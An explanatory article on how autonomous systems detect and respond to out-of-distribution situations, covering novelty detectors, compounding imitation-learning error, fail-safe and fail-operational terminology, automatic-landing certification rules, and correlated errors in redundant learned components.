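# How autonomous systems should react when they detect a situation outside their training

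## Learned systems, their training environment and novelty alarms

An autonomous system is a machine that acts with little or no human supervision. Examples include driverless taxis, delivery robots, drones, uncrewed ships and some spacecraft. Many of them contain learned components, such as object recognition, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules an engineer wrote. The training data and simulations cover a limited range of situations, called the training environment. Sooner or later the machine encounters a situation that differs from all of these in a way that matters to its task. Engineers call this novelty, and the statistical term is "out-of-distribution".

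A novelty detector is software that scores how unfamiliar the current input is and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The alarm signals only that the input is unfamiliar, not whether the machine should stop, continue with a simpler controller, work out what it is facing, or ask a person. The machine's reaction is whatever it does differently because of the alarm.

### From sensors to steering

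*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) divides the work of an autonomous system into four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. In a driverless car, cameras and other sensors first record the surroundings. Perception software then identifies objects and their movements, such as a cyclist nine metres ahead who is drifting left. Planning software predicts what may happen next and chooses a course of action. Controllers then steer and brake to follow the chosen path.

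Some of these stages use learning more than others. In *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection*, Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang (2021) describe perception in such vehicles as mostly learned and the controllers as conventionally engineered. Hodge and colleagues place learned components in the deciding stage as well. Some recent robots merge the two middle stages by using a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction directly into arm movements.

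The difference matters for safety because it affects what engineers can test against. They build a conventional controller from a specification that should list everything it must do. For a traffic-sign recogniser, they start with photographs labelled with the right answers, and a training program adjusts the recogniser until its answers match the labels. The photographs take the place of the specification, so if they leave out a situation, no document records what the recogniser should do in it.

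### An answer for every input

The finished recogniser assigns every camera image to one of the sign classes. Unless engineers add a way for it to abstain, it also classifies a shop logo or a smear of mud as a sign.

A learned component's confidence often stays high on inputs outside its training. Rausch and colleagues trained an ordinary image classifier on seven of the ten handwritten digits and then showed it 100 images of letters. It classified 69 of them as digits with more than 99% confidence.

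Robot policies, the learned components that choose a robot's movements, can also carry on as usual when the situation has changed. Many researchers score these policies on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks such as putting a bowl on a stove. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, point out that its test tasks differ from the training tasks only by barely visible changes in where objects start, so high scores reflect performance inside the training environment. When they removed the target object, a bottle of salad dressing, the arm still reached for the usual spot and closed its gripper on air. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm made nearly the same movement as before.

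In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed one aspect of a scene at a time and measured how much each change reduced performance. The table gives the percentage of tasks that three of the ten policies they tested completed.

| Policy | Unchanged scene | Camera moved | Arm starts in another pose | New lighting | New background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 78.5 |
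| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 92.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 59.1 | 80.0 |

How different a scene looks is a poor predictor of how much a model's performance will drop. New surfaces behind the objects lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score by under five points, while a new starting pose for its own arm, which a human observer might not notice, lowered it by sixty. This is why the definition of novelty includes the words "in a way that matters to the task", and it suggests that any detector that compares images may have trouble.

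Newer policies lose less performance when scenes change. *RoboSeed* (2026), an evaluation of robot policies, reports that ABot-M0's success rate fell from 96.75% on the standard tasks to 80.03% across the 10,030 changed scenes of LIBERO-Plus, without extra training.

The most recent test, *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), found a larger drop. It ran seven policies through 22 kinds of disturbance, and success rates fell from between 79 and 97% to between 40 and 63%. The best policy, π0.5, fell from 97% to 62.7%. Some of the drop probably comes from the test set-up. Even at its mildest setting, every disturbance lowered π0.5's success rate by at least 21 points, including image compression that a person would hardly see, and the policy did better with five irrelevant objects on the table (93%) than with one (75.5%). Comparisons between severity levels are safer, and they still show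 a steep decline. π0.5 fell from 65% to 0.5% as motion blur went from mild to strong.

### Compounding error

Recognising a sign is a single decision, but a car or a robot makes many decisions in a row, and each one changes what its sensors record next. A small steering error puts the car slightly off its path. The camera then records the road from an angle that is rarer in the training data, so the next steering command is more likely to be wrong, and the car moves further off.

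*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the effect of this process in imitation learning, where a policy learns to copy an expert's actions from recordings. Suppose a task lasts T steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and the policy picks a different action from the expert with probability ε per step, measured on the situations the expert encountered. The chance that the policy makes a first mistake during the task is at most Tε. After that mistake, it may be in situations the expert never visited, where its error rate is unknown, so in the worst case it incurs the full penalty of 1 on every remaining step. At most T steps remain, so the expected extra penalty is at most Tε × T, or εT².

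For example, a policy that acts ten times a second takes 100 steps in ten seconds, so T is 100. If it errs once in a thousand steps and no mistake leads to another, the expected number of mistakes is 0.1, whereas the bound allows up to 10. Over twenty seconds, the expected number doubles to 0.2 and the bound quadruples to 40.

Such growth does occur in some problems. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a case in which a program predicts a sequence from its own previous output, and the expected number of mistakes has an exact formula:

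T/2 + 1/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)] / (4ε)

With ε at 0.001, this comes to 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps and 17.7 in 200. Both figures are about half the bound, but the number of mistakes still nearly quadruples when the task doubles in length.

The bound assumes the worst case, in which the system never recovers from a mistake. If a car has learned to return to its lane, drifting ten centimetres doesn't lead to further mistakes. Ross and colleagues based their training method, DAgger, on this idea. The policy acts, the expert labels the situations the policy reached, and the policy is retrained on the enlarged dataset. If a mistake and the recovery from it add at most u to the total loss, the bound on the extra loss shrinks to uεT, where ε is now the error rate in the situations the policy itself reaches.

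Later theory has produced both more and less favourable results. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that plain copying can keep the growth of error proportional to T without further help from the expert. Their result requires a particular training objective (the logarithmic loss), a deterministic expert, and one policy for all time steps. It also requires the learner to match the expert's actions exactly with high probability, which is realistic for button presses but much less so for steering angles. For continuous actions, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove a result worse than the 2010 bound. In some control problems, the error of any smooth, deterministic copy of the expert grows exponentially with T, even though the physical system is stable and would settle down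 if left alone. They also identify ways to avoid this, using either demonstrations that spread widely enough over the possible states or less simple policies, such as those that commit to several actions at once.

Nearly all current robot policies predict several actions at once and carry them out in sequence, a practice called action chunking. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* that chunking reduces compounding error. On 90 LIBERO tasks, they got the same benefit from a policy that chose one action at a time from an observation several steps old. So the quadratic figure doesn't predict how much error a 2026 robot will accumulate.

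However, all of these results assume that the task and the physical world stay the same between training and use, which novelty makes untrue. In a novel scene, the error rate may already be far above ε at the first step, and each error can still carry the system further from its training conditions. An alarm is more useful at the start of such a chain of errors than a few seconds later.

### How a detector works, and what it misses

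One common detector relies on an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. Rausch and colleagues give a version small enough to follow in full:

1. Each image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels. The network passes these values through three inner layers of only 50 units each and must then rebuild all 784.
2. Training on 30,000 digit images adjusts the network so that the rebuilt image comes out as close as possible to the original. Because the middle is so narrow, the network cannot simply pass every pixel through. It has to exploit regularities in digits.
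3. After training, engineers compute the reconstruction error for every training image: the average squared difference between original and rebuilt pixels.
4. They set the threshold at the 99th percentile of those errors, so that 99 of every 100 training images fall below it.
5. In operation the network rebuilds each new image. An error above the threshold raises the alarm.

Such a detector can go wrong in two ways. A missed alarm is a novelty that passes without an alarm, and a false alarm is an alarm on a familiar input. (Where to put the threshold between them depends on what the reaction costs, a question for a later section.)

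The first trial repeated an earlier experiment by other researchers. The network trained on all ten digits, and the detector then flagged all 100 test images of letters as novel and passed all 100 of digits. Rausch and colleagues suspected that the detector succeeded simply because letters look different from digits, so they removed the digits 2, 3 and 5 from the training images and tested it on those. It missed 83% of them. A 5 has much the same strokes and curves as a 6 or a 9, so a network that can rebuild those can evidently rebuild a 5, even though the digit is new to it.

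Hodge and colleagues call the two kinds of change covariate shift and semantic shift. In a covariate shift, the inputs look different but the right answer for each stays the same, as when a system trained on daytime images drives at night. In a semantic shift, the answers themselves change, for instance because a new class of object appears. The simple autoencoder detected letters, which differ in both appearance and meaning, but almost entirely failed to detect a semantic shift that didn't change the inputs' appearance. Traffic has many situations that look alike but require different responses. Rausch and colleagues show two nearly identical street scenes with pedestrians near a zebra crossing. The car may drive on in one but must stop in the other.

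The ordinary classifier, with a 99% confidence threshold as a makeshift detector, had the opposite weakness. It missed 69 of the 100 letters but only 14 of the 100 unseen digits.

Rausch and colleagues then narrowed the autoencoder's middle layer to seven units, one per known digit, and enlarged the layers around it, which cut the misses on unseen digits from 83% to 8%. Next, instead of comparing pixels, they ran the classifier on both the original image and the rebuilt one and counted any disagreement between the two results as novelty. This version missed none of the 100 unseen digits and none of the 100 letters, but it raised a false alarm on 20 of the 100 familiar digits.

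This result is a good demonstration but weak evidence for a road vehicle. No misses in 100 trials is compatible with a true miss rate of about 3%, and the researchers chose the network's layout by trying several on this same task. They also argue that false alarms are less critical for safety than missed ones. That is plainly right for a detector that only marks images for later study, but doubtful for a car that brakes at every alarm, since it would brake in one familiar scene in five, when the car behind does not expect it. The detector was meant for on-board use as one half of a monitoring design called the dependability cage, in which an alarm can trigger a change in driving.

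### Novelty, leaving the domain, faults and hazards

Novelty, departure from the operational design domain, a component fault and a hazard are different conditions, and each can occur without the others. People who discuss alarms often treat them as one.

The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which engineers specify a system to work, such as types of road, weather, speeds and times of day. Safety claims apply only within it. Engineers define this domain in writing, but the training environment depends on what the data happened to contain, so the two do not coincide. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car built for the European market. A Chinese traffic sign is outside its domain. A rare European sign is inside the domain, but the recogniser may never have learned it if only a few training images showed it.

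Suppose the rare sign lifts a speed limit. Novelty is then the only issue, because the car is where it should be, every part works, and misreading the sign would only leave it driving slowly.

A self-driving taxi that its operator has specified for one district might drive a single street past the district's border. The streets on both sides look alike, and the training data covered both. The taxi has left its domain, but nobody is in danger, and a novelty detector has nothing to flag because the inputs are still familiar. Leaving the domain can also be deadly, and the system may have no way of detecting that it has left. *Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues, 2026) simulates an autonomous ship among crewed vessels, one of which slows down in a way that the autonomous ship's specification did not cover. With a fixed controller,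 the autonomous ship collided.

A component fault means that a part no longer works as designed. If a car's backup steering motor fails while the main one works, the camera images stay familiar, the car stays in its domain, and the only danger is a second failure.

A hazard is a situation that can lead to harm, such as a pedestrian stepping onto a zebra crossing in front of a moving car. Suppose the training data contain thousands of such scenes, the crossing lies within the domain, and the car works properly. The car then needs to brake as usual, and a novelty alarm would not help.

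The conditions can overlap in practice, and then an alarm cannot tell them apart. Hodge and colleagues list several causes of unfamiliar data, including cameras that have begun to blur, loose sensor mountings, and a program that reads Fahrenheit as Celsius. All three are faults, but the detector can register them as novelty. Fog heavier than the designers allowed for can blur an image much as a failing lens does, and may produce the same reconstruction error.

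A recogniser can also fail without triggering a novelty alarm. It may not have learned a sign that was in its training images, because the settings that gave the best average score performed poorly on that class. Hodge and colleagues count this gap as out-of-distribution with respect to the model. An autoencoder trained on the same images would probably reconstruct the sign accurately, so the wrong answer would reach the planner treated as familiar.

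## What fail-safe, fail-degraded and fail-operational mean

Engineers have three common terms for how a machine can respond when a part breaks. A fail-safe machine gives up its function in a way that keeps people safe. On a train with air brakes, for example, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst hose stops the train. A fail-degraded machine keeps working, but less well. Many car engines have a "limp-home" mode that lets the driver continue a trip at reduced speed. A fail-operational machine keeps working as well as before.

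Researchers now apply these terms to machines that have detected novelty, but they don't all mean the same thing by them. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2022) lists 22 publications on automated driving that use such terms without defining them. ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electronics in cars, doesn't define them either. Stolte and colleagues therefore wrote their own definitions, which are precise enough to apply to a whole car or to a single motor inside it.

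### Four criteria

To classify a system, they ask four questions in a fixed order:

1. Does the system have a fault?
2. Is the system in a safe state despite the fault?
3. Does it still provide its specified function?
4. How does its available performance compare with its nominal performance?

A fault is an abnormal condition that can cause a part to fail. A safe state is one in which the system poses no unreasonable risk, so it may still carry some risk below that threshold. Risk combines the probability and severity of harm, and harm here means injury to people. A delivery drone that shuts down over an empty field and wrecks itself can therefore count as safe.

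A system's function is what it does in its surroundings, such as steering a car. Its performance is how well, how fast or how much it does this. Nominal performance is the level engineers expect when the system has no fault, and available performance is the level it can deliver now.

Stolte and colleagues combine the second and third questions into one number, the operability o(f), where f stands for the set of faults present:

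- o(f) = 1 if the system is in a safe state and provides its specified function.
- o(f) = 0 if the system is in a safe state but does not provide its specified function.
- o(f) = −1 in every other case.

They write available performance as p_a(f) and nominal performance as p_nom. Every term then follows from the answers.

| Term | Fault present? | Operability | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | no | o = 1 | p_a ≥ p_nom |
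| Fail-operational | yes | o(f) = 1 | p_a(f) ≥ p_nom |
| Fail-degraded | yes | o(f) = 1 | p_a(f) < p_nom |
| Fail-safe | yes | o(f) = 0 | does not apply |
| Fail-unsafe | yes | o(f) = −1 | does not apply |

The value −1 covers fail-unsafe systems whether or not they still work, because performance only counts once a system is in a safe state. A car that loses its steering in a bend gets −1, and so does a robot arm that still welds perfectly after the sensor that should stop it near people has failed.

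The formula for fail-safe is slightly looser than the definition in words, which requires a system to give up its function and move to a *well-defined* condition that keeps it in a safe state. A machine that crashes and happens to end up harmless also has o(f) = 0, but engineers would be unwise to rely on that happening again, because nobody designed it to.

### Two motors on one steering rack

Stolte and colleagues illustrate the terms with a steer-by-wire system, which steers the car purely by electronics. A computer calculates the torque the steering needs and divides it between two electric motors, A and B. Both motors push the same steering rack, so their torques add up. Their example uses only symbols, but the numbers here are made up for illustration.

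Suppose the specification requires 10 newton metres (N·m) of torque in either direction. A moving car needs only 6 N·m to steer safely. The rest is for turning the wheels while the car stands still, when the tyres resist most. Motor A can supply up to 8 N·m.

Motor A now develops a fault, and a protective mechanism switches it to a state in which it produces no driving or braking torque. The table shows the result for three sizes of motor B.

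| Motor B can supply | What the car can still do | o(f) | The steering system is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 N·m | everything in the specification | 1 | fail-operational |
| 7 N·m | steer safely while moving, but not turn its wheels at a standstill | 1 | fail-degraded |
| 4 N·m | not steer safely while moving | −1 | fail-unsafe |

With the 4 N·m motor, the system could be fail-safe only if the car stayed safe without proper steering. That may be true in a car park, where the car can stop, but it isn't true on a motorway bend.

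In all three rows, motor A stops performing its function and moves to a defined condition. Whether this makes it fail-safe depends on motor B. If motor B is the 4 N·m motor, a moving car is in danger, so motor A is not fail-safe. If motor B is either of the larger motors, the car stays safe, motor A's operability is 0, and motor A is fail-safe. In the first row, a fail-safe motor is therefore part of a fail-operational steering system.

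The system is fail-operational partly because the motor is fail-safe. Without the protective mechanism, motor A might push the wrong way with its full 8 N·m. Motor B would have to use 8 of its 12 N·m to cancel that push, leaving only 4 N·m, which is not enough to steer safely.

Nominal performance is the level the specification requires, and a system may be capable of more. With the larger motor B and no faults, the two motors can deliver 20 N·m together, twice the specified torque. Because engineers choose the nominal figure, they also influence which label the system gets. If they had specified only 6 N·m, the system with the 7 N·m motor would have been fail-operational with the same hardware. To interpret a claim that a product is fail-operational, a reader therefore needs to know what performance its maker promised.

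### Each term holds for a stated set of faults

Take the steering system with the 12 N·m motor B, and assume that either motor can fail by going torque-free. Four combinations of faults are possible:

- With no fault, the system is operational.
- If motor A fails, motor B supplies 12 N·m and the system is fail-operational.
- If motor B fails, motor A supplies 8 N·m and the system is fail-degraded.
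- If both fail, nothing steers the car and the system is fail-unsafe while the car is moving.

The statement "this steering system is fail-operational" is incomplete because it can be true for one fault and false for another. Stolte and colleagues therefore apply each term to a specific combination of faults, not to the whole system. A label for the whole system would have to hold for every combination, including any that the analysis overlooked.

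A system with n distinct faults has 2^n possible fault combinations, which is 1,024 for ten faults and more than a billion for thirty. Car engineers often limit the problem by assuming that only one fault occurs at a time, but then the label covers only single faults. Stolte and colleagues call knowing every combination "challenging to say the least". They also concede that it may not be practical to divide the problems of a real, complex system into separate, countable faults. When they published, nobody had tested the definitions in the industrial development of a safety-critical system. The definitions also assume that the system's specification is complete, and novel situations undermine that assumption.

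### Safety depends on the surroundings

Whether a condition is safe often depends on what other systems and people do. The torque-free motor is safe because a second motor takes over. A car that pulls over after a fault is safe only if other drivers see it and adapt.

Stolte and colleagues show the same dependence inside an automated car with an emergency system called Safe Halt, developed in the German research project UNICARagil. It works as follows:

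1. The normal driving software plans the car's ordinary path. It also plans an emergency path that ends at a stopping place, with a maximum speed for each point along the way.
2. A separate perception system watches the emergency path for obstacles.
3. Safe Halt uses both to work out how the car can brake along that path without hitting anything.
4. A selector monitors the health of the other parts. If the normal software can no longer keep the car safe, the selector switches the car to Safe Halt's plan.

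After such a failure, the normal driving software has an operability of −1, because on its own it would leave the car in danger. The car as a whole has an operability of 0, since it gives up the trip and stops safely. A fail-unsafe component can thus be part of a fail-safe car. The arrangement has two conditions. The selector itself must be fail-operational, and the stopped car must really be in a safe state. Stolte and colleagues assume the latter for their example and say that proving it needs further research. (The usual name for the condition in which such a car ends its trip is the minimal risk condition, which a later section covers.)

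For the same reason, they leave out a fourth popular term, fail-silent, which engineers use for a component that stops producing any output after a failure. If neighbouring components expect a constant signal, however, sudden silence is also a signal, and its effect depends on how they respond. Components that operate only occasionally usually indicate when they have shut down. For instance, when a car's electronic stability control switches itself off, an indicator alerts the driver.

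That indicator is useful because there is a driver to respond to it. In the highly automated vehicles that Stolte and colleagues consider, nobody on board is expected to take over, so designers cannot rely on a driver to make a component's failure safe.

### Competing meanings of "fail-operational"

Stolte and colleagues also sorted the published definitions of "fail-operational", and found that authors use the word for quite different behaviour.

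In eleven of the publications, a fail-operational system reacts to a fault by ending normal operation and moving to a defined state, which most of the authors call a safe state. Six of these definitions require only that a core function keep working until the system reaches that state. One requires full function during that transition, and the other four are too vague to classify. In four other publications, the system keeps its full function and continues normal operation. A 2019 white paper by a group of carmakers and suppliers instead requires that a fault not lead to a safety-related situation.

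Other fields have the same split. Hermann Kopetz, who writes on real-time computing, calls a system fail-operational if it still provides a minimal level of service after a failure. Mogens Blanke and other control engineers use the term only for a system whose objectives and performance stay the same after any single failure.

The steering system with the 7 N·m motor can get a car to the hard shoulder, so many authors in the group of eleven would call it fail-operational, while Stolte and colleagues would call it fail-degraded. A buyer who took "fail-operational" in the strict sense would expect more from the system than it can deliver.

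Much of the disagreement probably comes from different ideas of what the function is. If a driverless taxi's function is to take passengers to their destination, a controlled stop at the roadside ends that function, and the taxi is fail-safe. If its function is to keep a moving vehicle under control, that function continues while the taxi steers and brakes towards the roadside. Both definitions are reasonable, but they lead to different labels for the same manoeuvre.

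Stolte and colleagues chose the strict sense of fail-operational, in which the system keeps its function with at least nominal performance. They had set out to follow the most common usage, which by the count above is not the strict one, but they also wanted terms that do not overlap. If fail-operational included reduced operation, it would be unclear what the term fail-degraded adds.

The term "fail-safe" causes less confusion, though not everyone uses it the same way. Niklas Möller and Sven Ove Hansson, who write about engineering safety, reserve it for a system designed not to fail at all and use "safe fail" for what nearly everyone else calls fail-safe.

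The phrase "fail-operational reaction" uses "fail-operational" in the looser sense. Researchers working on the dependability cage, the monitoring design for which Rausch and colleagues intended their novelty detector, use the phrase for any reaction that brings the system to a state of acceptable risk, including slowing down or stopping. A car that detects an unfamiliar scene and stops safely has therefore carried out a fail-operational reaction, although the car itself is fail-safe in the strict sense. From here on, "fail-operational" has the strict sense except in the phrase "fail-operational reaction", which keeps the meaning these researchers give it.

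### Fail-passive and fail-operational automatic landing

Aviation regulators have had a definition of "fail-operational" for aircraft that land in fog since at least the 1970s. An automatic landing system flies the approach, raises the nose just above the runway (the flare) and touches down. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Certification Specifications and Acceptable Means of Compliance for All-weather Operations (CS-AWO)* (2022) sets the overall standard that automatic landing must be at least as safe as manual landing. Manufacturers may not improve their failure figures by arguing that only a small share of landings are automatic.

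EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.101 Applicability* (2022) distinguishes two main types of landing system. When a fail-passive system fails, the aircraft does not deviate significantly in flight path or attitude and stays in trim, meaning it holds its course without steady pressure on the controls. The pilot then takes over, because the system does not complete the landing. When part of a fail-operational system fails, the parts that still work can complete the approach, flare and landing.

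Whether an automatic landing system is fail-passive or fail-operational often depends on how many autopilots it has. Two autopilots that check each other can form a fail-passive system. When they disagree, the comparison doesn't show which one is wrong, so the safe response is to disconnect. With three, the two that still agree can outvote the faulty one, continue the landing and keep checking each other. Two autopilots are also enough for a fail-operational system if each has its own monitor that can detect its faults.

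The crew of a fail-operational aircraft responds to a failure differently depending on the aircraft's height. The manufacturer sets an alert height, which under EASA rules is at least 100 feet above the runway and normally no more than 300. If one of the redundant systems fails above that height, the crew breaks off the landing and climbs away (a go-around), unless they can continue under the rules for better visibility. If it fails below the alert height, they ignore the failure and land.

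The right response to a first failure depends on the aircraft's height, because the failure removes its protection against a second one. EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022) requires a fail-operational system to behave as a fail-passive one after a failure removes its fail-operational capability. The aircraft can still land itself, but after a second failure the pilot would have to take over and may see almost nothing. At 1,000 feet, a go-around avoids that risk and takes only a few minutes. At 100 feet, the aircraft is only about ten seconds from the runway, so a second failure before touchdown is very unlikely.

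The agency also sets different limits on how often each type may fail. A fail-passive system may lose its ability to land the aircraft at most once in a thousand approaches, counting only losses below the decision height, the height at which the pilot must either see enough to land or go around. For a fail-operational system, total loss below the alert height must be "extremely remote". The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airworthiness Approval of Airborne Systems* defines that phrase as a probability between one in ten million and one in a billion per flight hour or per event. By that definition, the limit for a fail-operational system is at least ten thousand times stricter.

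The type of system also determines the weather in which an airline may land. The FAA's *Criteria for Approval/Authorization of All Weather Operations (AWO)* (2018) sets the lowest permitted visibility at the touchdown point at 600 feet for a fail-passive landing system, and at 300 feet for an aircraft whose systems for landing and then steering along the runway are both fail-operational.

With the fail-passive system, the pilot must be able to check, usually at 50 feet above the ground, that the aircraft will touch down in the right place. Visibility of 600 feet is enough for that check but, according to the FAA, not for a visual landing without guidance. If the system fails, the crew must therefore go around, unless the pilot judges that continuing is safer. With the fail-operational systems, nobody needs to see the runway to land. The 300-foot visibility limit exists because the crew must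 still steer the aircraft off the runway at low speed.

In Stolte and colleagues' terms, a fail-passive landing system is a fail-safe component whose safety depends on the pilot. Its operability after a failure is 0 if a pilot is ready to take over, but would be −1 for the same fault in the same equipment if nobody were at the controls.

A fail-operational landing system comes close to the strict sense, but only for a limited time. The FAA defines it as a system that can complete specified phases of an operation if any single component fails after a set point, such as the alert height. It has to keep working for a matter of seconds, until the aircraft has landed and slowed down. Stolte and colleagues' definition has no time limit. A car that develops a fault forty kilometres from its destination has no endpoint seconds away, and the term "fail-operational" alone does not specify how long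 the car should keep driving with its reserve already in use.

In 1977, the FAA relaxed its redundancy requirements for landing in fog. Its *Criteria for Approval of Category IIIa Landing Weather Minima* began to allow fail-passive systems for landings with a 50-foot decision height, in aircraft up to about the size of a Boeing 727. The agency said experience had shown that some of its earlier criteria were too strict.

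The same document requires that the redundant systems in a fail-operational design "must have no common failure modes", meaning that no single cause may disable them all. This requirement also matters outside aviation. The systems can be of different kinds, such as one that lands the aircraft automatically and another that gives the pilot computed guidance for landing by hand. Two identical autopilots with the same programming error would not meet this requirement, because the conditions that trigger the error in one would trigger it in the other.

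## Why a novel situation is not a component fault

Suppose a car carries two identical computers for object recognition, so that if a chip in one burns out, the other can take over. But if the camera shows a kind of vehicle that was missing from the training data, both computers run the same network on the same image and make the same mistake, so the second computer doesn't help.

The general argument runs as follows:

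1. A fail-operational system keeps working after a failure because it has spare parts.
2. Spare parts help to the extent that they fail independently of each other.
3. Learned components trained on similar data tend to err on the same unfamiliar inputs.
4. Duplicating a learned component therefore doesn't by itself make a system fail-operational towards novelty.

Engineers already accept that systems need backups and that the backups must be independent, so only the claim about learned components needs evidence. In *Sicherheitsanalysen von Fail-Operational-Systemen für einen Nachweis nach ISO 26262*, Schmid (2021) explains that highly automated cars need a second system for vehicle control because switching off is not safe when the driver has turned away from the road and can't take over at once. The safety case must then show that the two systems don't share causes of failure.

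### What shared errors cost

Two channels (complete chains from sensor to output) err independently if an error in one does not change the probability of an error in the other. If each errs once in 1,000 cases, both err together once in 1,000 × 1,000 cases, or once in a million. But if a tenth of each channel's errors come from situations that cause both to err, they err together about once in 10,000 cases, a hundred times as often.

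Adding more channels doesn't solve this. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives a simple model for the rate at which all of m channels err together:

joint error rate = π + (1 − π) × a^m

Here π is the share of cases that make every channel fail, and a is each channel's error rate in all other cases. In the example, π is 0.0001 and a is about 0.0009.

| Number of channels | All err together, if independent | All err together, if a tenth of errors are shared |
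|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 9,900 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |

The third channel has almost no effect, because nearly all the remaining errors are ones that every channel makes.

Researchers usually report the overlap as a correlation, ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for two channels that always err together. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help ...?*, derive a joint error rate of roughly ρp + p² for two channels with the same small error rate p. With p at 0.001 and ρ at 0.1, this again comes to about one in 10,000. Two channels get most of the benefit of independence only if ρ is about as small as p, here 0.001. They remark that correlations as low as 0.01 are already rare in nature.

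### Twenty-seven programs for one task

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports the best-known test of independence, which involved no machine learning. Knight and Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After a program passed 200 random test cases, the researchers ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

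The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded in more than 99.9% of cases. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same case about 126 times. This actually happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight programs failed at once. The common faults that Knight and Leveson had examined all involved programs from both universities.

The programmers made these mistakes independently. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically correct but not at the computer's limited precision. More than one overlooked that three points lie on a straight line both when the angle between them is 0 degrees and when it is 180. Some parts of the problem were apparently hard for everyone, and using separate teams could not remove that difficulty.

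Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one task and to small programs (the longest had 1,004 lines). They rejected only the reliability figures that assume independence, not the use of several versions. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and the two researchers answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, calling some statements about their work inaccurate. The tenfold excess is specific to these programs and would not carry over to a car, but separate development is not evidence of independence there either.

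### Shared errors among learned models

Learned components can also make the same mistakes because they were trained on the same data. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters, and other pairs to recognise photographs of animals and machines. When both networks in a pair learned from the same images, their errors had a correlation of 0.71 for letters and about 0.74 for photographs. Changing one network's layout or starting values made almost no difference. Giving each network its own half of the images lowered the correlations to about 0.58 for letters and 0.66 for photographs.

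Each letter network in the pairs with separate data was wrong on about 10% of images. If their errors had been independent, both networks in a pair would have been wrong on about 1% of images. Their errors had a correlation of 0.58, so both were wrong on about 6%.

Penalising each network during training for favouring the other's wrong answers reduced the overlap. The correlation for letters dropped below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to 72%. A milder penalty improved the pair's combined accuracy by nearly one percentage point.

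In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) tested seven object detectors on images from a driving simulator, counting both missed objects and false detections as errors. FCOS and SSD, which have different designs, were both wrong in 7.1% of cases, about 1.8 times the rate expected if their errors were independent. YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n, which belong to the same family, were both wrong in 14.5% of cases, about four times the independent rate. In a group of five detectors with different designs, all five were wrong in 4.4% of cases. If five detectors each erred independently in 20% of cases, all five would be wrong in about 0.03% of cases.

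Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 language models from 21 providers, and every model failed on the same 17 (5.2%). A calculation from pairwise correlations between the models predicted only about 2%. Pairwise correlations don't determine how often all members of a group fail on the same case, so the maker of a system with three or more channels has to measure that directly.

Choosing models from different developers gives only limited protection against shared errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) examined how often two models accept the same false claim, reading each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. With one method of reading the verdicts, shared acceptance of false claims fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, but with another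 it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Each model's accuracy mattered more than whether the two were related.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. When two such models both fail, a monitor that compares their answers would usually find agreement and raise no alarm.

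None of these experiments separates unfamiliar inputs from difficult ones, so the evidence for the claim about novelty is indirect, and some of it points the other way. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted their test images by how uncertain the two networks were. For the most uncertain eighth of the images, the correlation dropped to around 0.25 when the networks had learned from separate data. Where both networks were most certain, it was close to 1, though some of the apparent errors may be images with wrong labels. When a novel input leaves both networks unsure, they will therefore often give different answers, and the disagreement can serve as an alarm. A novel input that resembles something familiar is more likely to produce the same confident mistake in both. Duplication helps least with those mistakes, which are also the hardest to notice.

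### Different sensors and different methods

Engineers can combine sensors that work on different physical principles, or add a method that involves no learning, instead of installing the same component twice. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) argues for this. Bad weather affects cameras, but radar works well in it. Radar can react to irrelevant metal objects, which don't affect cameras. Fog and heavy rain impair both cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, but they lead to different mistakes. The camera may miss a real object, while the lidar may register one that isn't there because droplets reflect its light.

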